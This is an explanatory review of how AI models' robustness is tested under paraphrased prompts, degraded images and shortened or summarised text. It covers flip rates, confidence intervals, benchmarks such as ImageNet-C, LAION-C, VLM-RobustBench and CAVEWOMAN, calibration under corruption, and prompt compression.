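Two free-text answers can mean the same thing while sharing few words. In *Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase*, Bibra, Kumar and colleagues measured word overlap by dividing the number of words two answers share by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged only about 0.27 across paraphrases of a question, and the model that did best on the tasks had the least stable wording.

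Overlap is more useful for lists. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models with web search to recommend products. Two runs of the same prompt gave lists with an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, while rewordings such as "best" and "top" gave one of 0.288. Since the lists differed even when the prompt stayed the same, rewording doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.288 and a perfect score of 1. The researchers used separate prompts for the reruns, though, so the choice of prompts could explain some of the difference between the rerun and rewording scores.

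When answers are sentences, a tester can use an entailment model and count two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other. This allows for differences in wording, but it wrongly rejects an answer that is vaguer because the summary left out detail, such as "France" instead of "Lyon". The tester can instead require only that the answer from the summary follow from the answer from the full text. "It depends" would then always pass, so the tester also has to check that the answer is as specific as the summary allows.

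### Averages, worst cases and severity

When each question has several changed versions, an average flip rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A 10% rate could mean that one question in ten fails in every version, or that every question fails in one version in ten. *Same Question, Different Answers* therefore also counts the questions that a model gets right in every version and in at least one version. Across its 13 models, up to 47% of questions had conflicting results across versions.

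Both counts depend on the number of versions. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, it gets five out of five right 77% of the time and ten out of ten right 60% of the time. Counting any success has the opposite bias, because adding versions raises the score. Someone who guesses among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. These scores are comparable only when every question has the same number of versions, and a finite set may not include the worst case.

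Plotting inconsistency against severity shows where a model begins to fail. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) defines the flip rate at strength s as the share of inputs altered at that strength for which the model's answer changes. For a lossy change, s could be the JPEG quality or the share of a letter that a summary keeps. The flip rate should stay near the noise floor while the input still determines the answer, and may rise once it doesn't.

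The tester should use the same items at every level. Otherwise the curve may rise only because the strongly altered items were harder to begin with. Averaging the curve into one number, as corruption error does for images, hides whether the model declined steadily or collapsed at one point. Flip rates at 20% severity also can't be compared across types of change, since cutting 20% of a letter and lowering image quality by 20% may remove very different amounts of relevant information.

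### When only the format changes

A model may keep its answer but express it in a form the scoring program can't read. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, call one version of this output-mode collapse. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and gave them to five small models. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these responses contained the correct label. Liu and Meng say the other 78% or so fell entirely outside the set of permitted answers, but that figure may include wrong labels, since the two add up to 100%. An exact-match program would count nearly all of the prose as errors.

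Maiti and Chowdhury's *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* scores the answer and its format separately. Eight small models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and had to reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read. With the original instructions, 98.6% of one Qwen model's replies contained usable JSON. With two paraphrases, about 31% did, though the model's choice of category mostly stayed the same.

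In the hospital example, suppose 50 of the 100 answers scored as going from right to wrong were correct but written as sentences instead of letters. The true fall in accuracy is then 1 point rather than 6, the flip rate is 16%, and the excess is 8 points. Even a consistent format can mislead if the options move. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) converted substituted labels back to the original ones before scoring, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same choice.

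A scorer needs separate categories for a different answer, a refusal to guess and an unreadable reply. Converting every reply into one of the listed options would be a mistake, because the best response may be one that isn't listed, such as "The summary doesn't give the dose."

### How precise is the score?

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently across runs, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning the model more times reduces only prediction noise. Comparing the two conditions on the same questions can reduce data noise a lot, because a hard question is usually hard in both.

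For the hospital example, let b = 100 be the answers that went from right to wrong, c = 40 those that went the other way, and n = 1,000. The standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √136.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0117.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 3.7 to 8.3 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the 800 and 740 as results on unrelated questions, the interval would run from 2.3 to 9.7 points.

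The excess flip rate needs pairing too. Suppose 30 questions flip both with the summary and in the rerun, 180 flip only with the summary, and 50 flip only in the rerun. The same formula, with 180 and 50 in place of 100 and 40, gives an excess of 13 points with an interval of 10.1 to 15.9. This interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for the chance that a rerun has unusually few flips, so several reruns are necessary.

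These formulas assume that the items are independent, but versions of one item are not. If one paraphrase of a question confuses a model, the next probably will too. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons came from 200 letters with five summaries each, and the correlation ρ between flips on the same letter is 0.5. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1)ρ = 3, so the data give about as much precision as 333 independent comparisons. The interval around the 21% flip rate widens from ±2.5 points to ±4.4.

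One remedy is the clustered bootstrap. The tester draws letters at random with replacement, keeps all the summaries of each drawn letter together, recalculates the score, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these scores is the interval. Rane uses this method, as do Jack and colleagues, while Kamal and colleagues fit a statistical model that accounts for the correlation.

### Can a consistent model be consistently wrong?

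An unchanged answer isn't guaranteed to be right, and in the hospital example 90 of the 790 unchanged answers are wrong. Flips, however, give a minimum error rate without an answer key. If the correct answer stays the same, at least one of two different answers must be wrong, so the average error rate over the two versions is at least half the flip rate. With 21% flips, that minimum is 10.5%, and the actual average is 23%.

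High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. Two sets of answers that are each 95% correct can differ on at most 10% of questions, so some of the correlation between accuracy and consistency follows from arithmetic. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, larger Qwen3 models were both more accurate and more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering.

Mancoridis and Hitzig measured the self-consistency of ten models by having each one produce something and then judge it. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer the new question. They compared self-consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes (p = 0.036).

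The relationship held only across the ten models. Within a single model, self-consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The relationship also became much weaker without one test, which measured whether a model would approve its own incompletely justified answer, so a general habit of agreeing might explain part of it. The result concerns models that review their own work and may not apply to models whose inputs have changed, but it is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

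### A short protocol

A test of the hospital summaries could go as follows.

1. Choose a change that the system will meet in use, such as the summariser the hospital actually runs. Save every summary, so that all models and all reruns receive the same text.

2. Certify the change before looking at any answers, by checking whether each summary still determines the answer to its question. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 do.

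3. State the expected behaviour. For the 850, the model should give the same answer. For the other 150, it should say that the summary doesn't contain the answer, or give probabilities that match the possible letters.

4. Measure the noise floor with at least three runs of the letters and three of the summaries, in varying order, separately for each model and each of the two groups.

5. Score the groups separately. If 110 of the 210 flips fall among the 850 sufficient summaries, the flip rate there is 12.9%. With a floor of 8%, the excess is about 5 points rather than 13. The other 100 flips are among the 150 summaries that lack the answer, and many of them may be correct behaviour. In that group, the failures are confident guesses, including any among the 50 answers that stayed the same.

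## What have tests with degraded images found?

Most tests with degraded images count how often a model still gives the answer that was correct for the original image. Few check whether the degraded image still supports that answer, or whether the model becomes less confident when the image doesn't. Most scores therefore combine errors caused by the model's brittleness with errors that the lost information made unavoidable.

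### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the template for these tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects such as fog, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression.

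Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = 100 × [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7. On clean photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. With the same relative advantage on corrupted photographs, it would have scored about 55. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, networks had hardly improved since AlexNet.

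Their other benchmark, ImageNet-P, is closer to a consistency test because it needs no labels. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs for which the network's prediction changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean photograph instead. Comparing neighbours measures flickering better than drift. If a network predicts "dog" for the first 16 of 31 frames and "fox" for the rest, only one of the 30 neighbouring pairs differs, although half of the later frames have a different prediction from the first.

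### Why the old corruptions became familiar

Blur and noise were unfamiliar to networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Web photographs are often blurred, noisy or compressed, so models trained on them have been exposed to these corruptions many times. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found close matches for ImageNet-C pictures in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and also found that strong models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. A high score on ImageNet-C may still predict how a model will handle ordinary compressed photographs, but not how it will handle a new kind of damage.

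They therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. The mosaic replaces each tile of a picture with another photograph of similar colour. Three others redraw the picture in vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The last two cover it with geometric shapes or with "stickers", small patches cut from other photographs. Models had to sort the pictures into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "chair", so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people did the same task after seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five levels of distortion.

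| Distortion | EVA-G, the best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Shifted strips | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
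| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so the table is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Human accuracy is not always a reliable measure of how much information a degraded picture contains, since EVA-G got twice as many of the shape-covered pictures right as the best person did.

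Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted pictures still determined the right answer, a check few other benchmarks include. Much as in the parity test for robot commands, they trained a large network on about 336,000 distorted pictures and tested it on new ones. At the highest level of the vertical-line distortion, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the pictures had kept nearly all the information needed and the earlier failures were mostly due to brittleness. At the highest level of the mosaic, accuracy rose from 14.7% to only 47.7%. Either the mosaic had destroyed much of the information, or the network had failed to learn how to use it.

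### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have replaced plain classifiers in most recent tests. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the broadest of these, tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters under 133 settings, made up of 42 image changes at three severities each and seven with no severity level. The table gives some of the results on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a benchmark that depends heavily on the pictures. Figures are averages over nine models unless otherwise noted.

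| Change | Fall in accuracy (points) | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the image sixfold | 30.7 | Nearly, if nothing is cropped |
| Turning it upside down by reflection | 10.3 | Yes |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 | Yes |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | No |
| Left-right reflection | 6.9 | Yes |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | No |
| Swapping colour channels | 3.2 | Yes |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.3 (Qwen), 0.6 (InternVL) | No |

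The harm from degrading an image doesn't correspond to the amount of information lost. JPEG compression at quality 20 discards most of the fine detail but does almost no harm, while several reversible changes, which lose no information, do far more harm.

However, some of these falls in accuracy are not model failures, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key for every change. If a question asks which side of the picture a cup is on, a left-right reflection reverses the correct answer, and a model that answers correctly for the reflected picture is marked wrong. A model that calls a red car blue after the red and blue channels are swapped is behaving equivariantly, but it is also marked wrong. Channel swaps and greyscale both lower accuracy by 3.2 points, but on questions about colour, a model should change its answer after a channel swap and become unsure after greyscale,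 which removes the evidence it needs.

The enlargement result is also hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues give only the scale factor and say that they used interpolation, which estimates new pixels from their neighbours. If the model received the whole enlarged picture, almost no information was lost, and the 30-point fall shows striking brittleness. If the software cropped the picture back to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene remained, and much of the fall was unavoidable.

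They do provide a useful baseline by asking the same questions without any picture. The share of a picture's benefit that a change destroys is

(accuracy on clean images − accuracy on degraded images) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy without images).

On MMBench, pictures add 46.7 points on average, so the sixfold enlargement removes about two thirds of their benefit. On the harder MMMU-Pro questions, pictures add only 11.9 points. One small Qwen model scored slightly higher on average with degraded pictures than with clean ones, which is more a sign of how little it used the pictures than of robustness.

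The severity labels are unreliable too. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and smooths the result, and its mildest setting did more harm than its strongest. Only the smoothing increased with severity, so it may have hidden some of the shuffling at the stronger settings. Across all the MMBench results, scores fell less at some higher severity than at a lower one for 30% of the combinations of model and change. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a difference of one question is enough to count.

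Other studies partly disagree about compression. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, report that JPEG compression and motion blur dramatically worsened performance. Their tests included captioning, where a lost detail can spoil a caption even if it wouldn't change the answer to a multiple-choice question. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain such corruptions.

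Compression can also add content. The methods tested in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (2025) include generative ones, which can fill in plausible detail when they reconstruct a picture. An invented house number is worse than a smudged one because the model has no visible sign that the real number is missing.

The corruptions in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) are supposed to preserve the meaning of each task, yet they include removing the picture completely. No model should give a stable, confident answer to a question about a picture it can't see. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) makes better use of this kind of change, blacking out half, three quarters or all of each image to test whether a benchmark's questions require vision.

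### How much of an object can be hidden?

*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) found that networks that matched people on fully visible objects did not necessarily match them when most of the object was hidden. The paper also notes that a network that can recognize objects behind a plain mask may not recognize them behind other real objects.

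The shapes and stickers in LAION-C allow a more exact comparison. The table shows how much of the object they covered and how accurate the network was after training on the distorted pictures.

| Level | Hidden by shapes | Accuracy | Hidden by stickers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 99.4% | 66% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 73% | 98.6% | 77% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 93.6% | 86% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 85.9% | 90% | 31.8% |
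| 5 | 93% | 73.7% | 92% | 14.3% |

A trained network can therefore lose three quarters of an object with hardly any effect on its accuracy. Beyond that, the type of cover matters more than its size. With about 90% of the object hidden, the network was right 86% of the time when shapes covered it but only 32% of the time when stickers did. A sticker may show part of another animal or tool, so it adds misleading evidence as well as hiding the real evidence. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of accuracies for these distortions before training, and its averages for stickers after training also differ by about 6 points, so small differences in the table mean little.)

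People did much worse than this. Across all five levels, the best person identified an average of 40.4% of the objects under shapes and 35.7% of those under stickers. But the network had been trained on these exact distortions, and it could use the background. Li and colleagues suspect that even models without this training use the background. For example, a model could guess "boat" from the water around a hidden object without recognising the object itself. To test whether the object is still recognisable, a tester would have to hide or replace the background too.

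*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) takes another approach to the missing standard. It compares networks with the highest-scoring people on the same images and treats human accuracy as an estimate of the best possible accuracy. This is reasonable for ordinary photographs of partly hidden objects, but the LAION-C results show that human accuracy can be far below what an image allows.

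Vision-language models keep most of the benefit of seeing a picture even when a mask covers its middle. The largest mask lowered one Molmo2 model's MMBench score by 9.0 points and the largest Qwen model's by 5.7, or about 21% and 12% of what each gained from seeing the picture at all. Counting is harder for models. In *CAPTURe* (2025), models counted objects poorly both when a mask hid some of the objects and when there was no mask. The models improved substantially when given correct information about the visible objects, so counting those objects was much of the difficulty.

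### Recolouring

Recolouring tests are easiest to interpret when the question has nothing to do with colour. For *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 493 images with such questions and shifted the hue by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They applied each shift to the whole image, the object the question was about or the largest unrelated region, which gave nine recoloured versions of each image. People removed images whose changes looked unnatural or were too slight to notice.

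A model passed an item only if it answered correctly for the original image and all nine recoloured versions. InternVL2.5-78B passed 86.2% of items, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%. GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% when Liang and colleagues told it to reason step by step. Some failures may have had nothing to do with colour, because a model also failed an item if it got the original wrong or made a random error on any of the ten images. Asking about the original image ten times would have separated these effects from the effect of recolouring.

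They also converted images to greyscale for tasks that do involve colour. Accuracy fell on most tasks, as expected when the answer depends on colour. But most models did better on optical illusions and on finding camouflaged animals, where colour had misled them. About half the models improved at counting colours, but most of them had scored only 20% to 30% on the coloured images, so many of these changes may be due to random guessing.

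Networks can also have colour equivariance built in. For a hue shift, written as a rotation H of a pixel's colour values, Lengyel and colleagues prove it from the equation

(Hx) · ψ = x · (H⁻¹ψ),

where x is the pixel's colour and ψ is the colour a filter responds to. Turning the pixel's colour one way has the same effect as turning the filter's colour the other way, so copies of the filter in several hues can follow any of the permitted shifts.

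This equation fails when the software clips values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a half turn takes pure red, (1, 0, 0), to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No screen can show a negative amount of red, so the software clips −1/3 to 0. A duller red, (8/9, 2/9, 2/9), turns into the same colour, (0, 2/3, 2/3), without any clipping. Turning that colour back gives the duller red in both cases.

When Lengyel and colleagues shifted the hue of flower photographs, an ordinary network's accuracy fell drastically. Converting the photographs to greyscale prevented the drop but removed the purple-blue that distinguishes a monkshood from a snapdragon. The equivariant network, which has the symmetry built in, could still use colour and was less sensitive to the shift than the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues later built hue- and saturation-equivariant networks that made fewer errors than Lengyel's on six collections of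 colour-shifted images, although they describe the results as only competitive with an ordinary network's.

### Does confidence fall?

A model should become less confident when an image is too degraded to determine the answer. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested this by asking three commercial models to state their confidence. As the images became more corrupted, the models' accuracy fell but their confidence did not. Refusing to answer improved calibration, because some images were so distorted that a correct answer was nearly impossible.

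In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their internal confidence, measured as the average probability a model gave to the words of its own answer. The test used 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each, six kinds of degradation and two small models. In severe low light, one model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, which is no better than guessing. Its stated confidence fell by 0.03, to 0.87, and its internal confidence fell by 0.06. Ferdous did not check whether people could still recognise the food, but a confidence of 0.87 is too high for a model that is right 22% of the time, whether or not the picture still contains the answer.

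Internal confidence was more useful under milder degradation. With severe glare, this model was 87% accurate. Its internal confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for its stated confidence. Ferdous reports similarly high figures for clean images, but the model made only one mistake on those.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measured how image corruption changes the probabilities that models assign to all the answer options. They tested 13 open models on 849 questions, with 19 corruptions at five severities. In 12% of cases, a correct answer became wrong, and in 5% a wrong answer became correct. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions on which other models' answers varied under corruption.

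Their figures imply that the models were often confident in their new mistakes. For each answer, they measured the gap between the model's confidence and the answer's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). When a correct answer became wrong, this gap grew by 0.679 on average. The growth equals the new confidence minus (1 − the old confidence). Since the old confidence can't exceed 1, the average confidence in these wrong answers must have been at least 0.679.

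However, the paper's summary score, which is based on the same gap, can reward overconfidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a correct answer on a clean image, but the corrupted image supports that answer with a probability of only 60%. If the model lowers its confidence to 60%, the gap grows by 0.35 when it is right and 0.55 when it is wrong, for an average score of −0.43. If it stays at 95%, the gap grows by 0 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong, for a better average score of −0.36. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors lowering confidence (0.24) over staying at 95% (0.36). The summary score also penalizes some combinations of confidence and correctness, but those penalties don't apply here.

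A newer benchmark, *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), asks models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high on clean and corrupted inputs, and counts the wrong answers given with high confidence. This is cruder than measuring confidence from the models' probabilities, but it works for commercial models that don't provide them.

### What happens when corruptions combine?

Real photographs often have several defects at once, but most benchmarks apply one at a time. Sui and colleagues do this so that they can trace each effect to its cause, and they list mixed corruptions as a gap. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every corrupted picture in ImageNet-C as a lightly compressed JPEG, which incidentally added a second, slight defect.

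Ferdous's low-light test is a stronger mixture, since it darkens each picture and then adds noise. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, darkening pictures to 10% of their brightness lowered the Qwen models' scores by about 4 points, and the strongest "shot" noise, which imitates the graininess of dim light, lowered them by about 5. Ferdous darkened pictures less, to 15%, but also added noise, and an older, smaller Qwen model did no better than guessing. These results suggest that darkening and noise together may do more harm than either alone, but only weakly, because the models and questions differ.

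Suppose two areas of a picture differ by 100 brightness levels, and noise shifts each pixel by about 20. Darkening the picture to 15% of its original brightness shrinks the difference to 15. Noise added before the darkening shrinks to about 3, so the areas remain easy to tell apart, but noise added afterwards stays at about 20 and can hide the difference. The two orders are different elements of the monoid, and testing darkness and noise separately measures neither. To test for photographs taken at night and sent through a messaging app, a tester should therefore darken the picture, add the noise and then compress it.

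## What have tests with shortened and summarised text found?

Most tests with shortened text, like those with degraded images, don't check whether the changed input still contains the information needed to answer the question. Where researchers have checked, the missing text usually explains more of the errors than the model does.

### Deleting words by grammatical class

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) shortened questions with a program that labels each word's part of speech and deletes whole classes of words. Each level of shortening removes everything the previous level did, and more. The table shows how the rules would shorten a made-up question if the program labelled every word correctly.

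| Level | What stays | The question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything | A box holds 40 tablets. A nurse takes 12 tablets from the box in the morning and returns 5 in the evening. The pharmacy then adds 20 tablets to the box. How many tablets does the box hold at midnight? |
| 1 | All but articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few similar classes | box holds 40 tablets. nurse takes 12 tablets box morning returns 5 evening. pharmacy then adds 20 tablets box. How many tablets does box hold midnight? |
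| 2 | Nouns, verbs and numbers | box holds 40 tablets nurse takes 12 tablets box morning returns 5 evening pharmacy adds 20 tablets box tablets does box hold midnight |
| 3 | Nouns and numbers | box 40 tablets nurse 12 tablets box morning 5 evening pharmacy 20 tablets box tablets box midnight |
| 4 | The first 15 words of level 3 | box 40 tablets nurse 12 tablets box morning 5 evening pharmacy 20 tablets box tablets |

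The answer is 53 (40 − 12 + 5 + 20), which is still easy to work out at level 1. At level 3 the verbs are gone, so a reader can't tell whether the nurse removed or added 12 tablets, and a good model should no longer give a confident answer. Level 2 can distort other questions more, because it drops "not" along with the other adverbs.

Eight models each answered 11,465 items from five standard tests at every level. They were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four small open models. (The paper lists GPT-5.4 with an August 2025 identifier for GPT-5, so the tested model may have been GPT-5.) The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

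| Level | GPT-5.4, arithmetic problems | GPT-5.4, easy science | GPT-4o, yes or no about a passage | Haiku 4.5, common sense | Longest reply allowed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 81.5 | 52.3 | 400 |
| 1 | 82.8 | 56.1 | 74.1 | 20.4 | 300 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 24.5 | 35.7 | 9.2 | 200 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 150 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 20 |

The lowest scores don't reliably show how often models gave wrong answers, because Adeyemi and colleagues count any reply without a recognisable answer as wrong. A model that points out that the question makes no sense scores the same as one that confidently gives the wrong number. At level 3, GPT-4o got 5.7% of the yes-or-no questions right, while random guessing would get about half, so it almost certainly gave no usable answer most of the time. That may have been the right response. At level 4, nearly every reply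 reached the 20-token limit, so many probably stopped before giving an answer.

Prompt format affects accuracy even when the input is complete. Haiku answered 19.1% of the unaltered science questions correctly in this experiment. In another part of the study, it answered 96.9% of the same questions correctly when instructed to reason step by step and put the answer on a final line.

Shorter questions also tended to produce longer replies. At level 1, GPT-5.4 received 15.3 fewer input tokens per question on average but produced 18.0 more output tokens. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so its average cost rose by 15.4%. The average cost rose by 3.1% for Haiku and 5.1% for Sonnet, and fell by 2.6% for GPT-4o. On individual tests the increase reached 80% at level 1 and was larger at deeper levels.

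### Correct answers and matching answers

Adeyemi and colleagues also checked whether each reply matched the model's own reply to the full question, using an entailment model to test whether each of the two replies implied the other. A reply could match or not, and be correct or not, which gives four outcomes. Their averages for three models on three tests imply the following shares for questions shortened to level 1.

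| | Matches the reply to the full question | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26% | 27% |
| Wrong | 20% | 27% |

The paper reports that 53% of replies are correct, 46% match, and 27% are correct but don't match. The other shares follow by subtraction. A test that used only entailment would pass the 46% that match, more than two fifths of which are wrong, and fail the other 54%, half of which are correct. At level 2, the share of replies that are wrong and don't match rises from 27% to 59%.

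Some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation in how a model explains itself. Adeyemi and colleagues compared each reply with a single reference reply, so they have no measure of how much replies vary when the input stays the same.

The study's headline figure comes from a separate experiment on output compression, in which the models received the full question but had to answer tersely. Across the six models that don't usually reason at length, 51.9% of the terse replies were correct but no longer matched the unrestricted reply. This is unsurprising, because a bare "yes" can't entail a paragraph of reasoning. Since the input was complete, the figure is not evidence about lossy inputs. Accuracy often held up well, with GPT-5.4's arithmetic score falling only from 96.9% to 96.3%.

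### Compressors that choose which words to delete

Companies charge for commercial models by the token, so engineers have built programs that try to delete only unimportant words. LLMLingua-2, one of the best known, is a small network trained to keep or delete each token. When Adeyemi and colleagues used it to halve the length of questions, three models got only 20% to 35% of arithmetic problems right.

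One of their examples shows why. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The compressed problem still mentions the muffins but not the four eggs, so a model that answers $26 (13 eggs at $2 each) has read the compressed text correctly. On multiple-choice science questions, LLMLingua-2 deleted the letters that label the options, and accuracy fell to 6% or 7%.

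Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models*, tested LLMLingua-2 on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On 250 arithmetic problems, halving the prompt lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 25.6%. Only 35.6% of answers stayed the same. The flip rate was much higher than the drop in accuracy because many wrong answers changed into other wrong answers.

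They also asked LLaDA to rebuild each problem from its compressed version. The rebuilt problems scored 0.936 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but the model's answers to them matched its original answers only 35.2% of the time. Rebuilding the text did not make its answers more consistent. A model can restore the grammar of a compressed problem, but it has to guess any numbers that were deleted.

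Huang and colleagues suspect that diffusion models are especially sensitive to missing words because they use the whole prompt in every round. Their evidence for this is thin. LLaDA solved 24.4% of problems in both versions, which is close to the 22% that an earlier study found for ordinary language models, and missing quantities would hurt either kind of model.

### Which tasks tolerate shortening?

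Compression seems to harm summarising less than arithmetic. When LLaDA summarised full and compressed versions of the same texts, the two summaries scored 0.944 for similarity on news and 0.910 on conversations. But the rebuilt arithmetic problems scored a similar 0.936 even though most of their answers had changed, so these scores can't show that the summaries kept the important facts.

Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cmprsr*, demonstrate this more clearly with meeting transcripts. They used LLMLingua-2 to cut the transcripts to about 10%, 30% or 50% of their length, then had a model summarise them and answer questions about them. As more text remained, the summaries' similarity to summaries of the full transcripts rose only from 0.86 to 0.90, while accuracy on the questions rose from 0.16 to 0.42.

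There is still good reason to expect deletion to affect some tasks more than others. The gist of a meeting appears in many sentences, so deleting half the words leaves plenty of evidence for it, but a price or a dose may appear only once. The effect depends on whether the deletion removes the only copy of something the answer depends on. GPT-5.4 lost only 8 points on arithmetic when its input lacked articles and prepositions, because the numbers and verbs were still there, whereas LLMLingua-2 sometimes deletes the numbers.

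Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, tested fixed rules for deleting words on 1,242 prompts and found that common-sense questions failed most systematically under heavy deletion. Many of these questions ask for the most plausible way to continue a short passage, so most of the words are probably clues. The rules keep "not", "no" and "never" because deleting a negation can reverse a prompt's meaning while barely shortening it. Chokshi scored the replies by their similarity to the original replies, a method with the weakness just described.

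In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for good combinations of such rules. As the required compression increased, the best combinations shifted from deleting words to keeping whole sentences, which at least keeps a number with what it counts.

They tested each combination by checking whether a model could answer from the compressed text directly, and whether it could answer after a different model had rebuilt the passage. If the model could answer only from the rebuilt passage, the compressed text probably still contained the information, but in a form the model couldn't use. If it failed both times, that suggests the information was lost, though the rebuilding model may also have made mistakes.

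### Asking a summary the document's questions

The most direct test of a summary is to write questions from the document and answer them from the summary alone. In *LongSumEval* (2026), the answering model must reply "unanswerable" when the summary lacks the information and may not infer what is missing, which guards against answers from memory. *RECON* (2025) reports a small check of this kind, in which 14 of 100 summaries written to help answer particular questions had lost relevant information from the source.

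Tests need separate questions to check whether a summary keeps the conditions attached to a claim. A summary of a letter can keep "aspirin is safe" but drop "unless the patient takes a blood thinner", and asking whether the letter mentions aspirin wouldn't reveal the omission. *KEEP-Bench* (2026) therefore looks specifically at evidence that holds only under a condition and evidence that supports conflicting answers.

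A fair comparison also requires compressed texts of the same length. Zakazov and colleagues conclude that models that rewrite a transcript beat LLMLingua-2 when only a tenth of the text may remain. But the five most accurate rewriting models kept 17% to 29% of the text, while LLMLingua-2 kept 9%. Where the lengths were close, accuracy was 0.34 with LLMLingua-2, which kept 27% of the text, and 0.29 with the rewriting model GPT-4.1 mini, which kept 30%.

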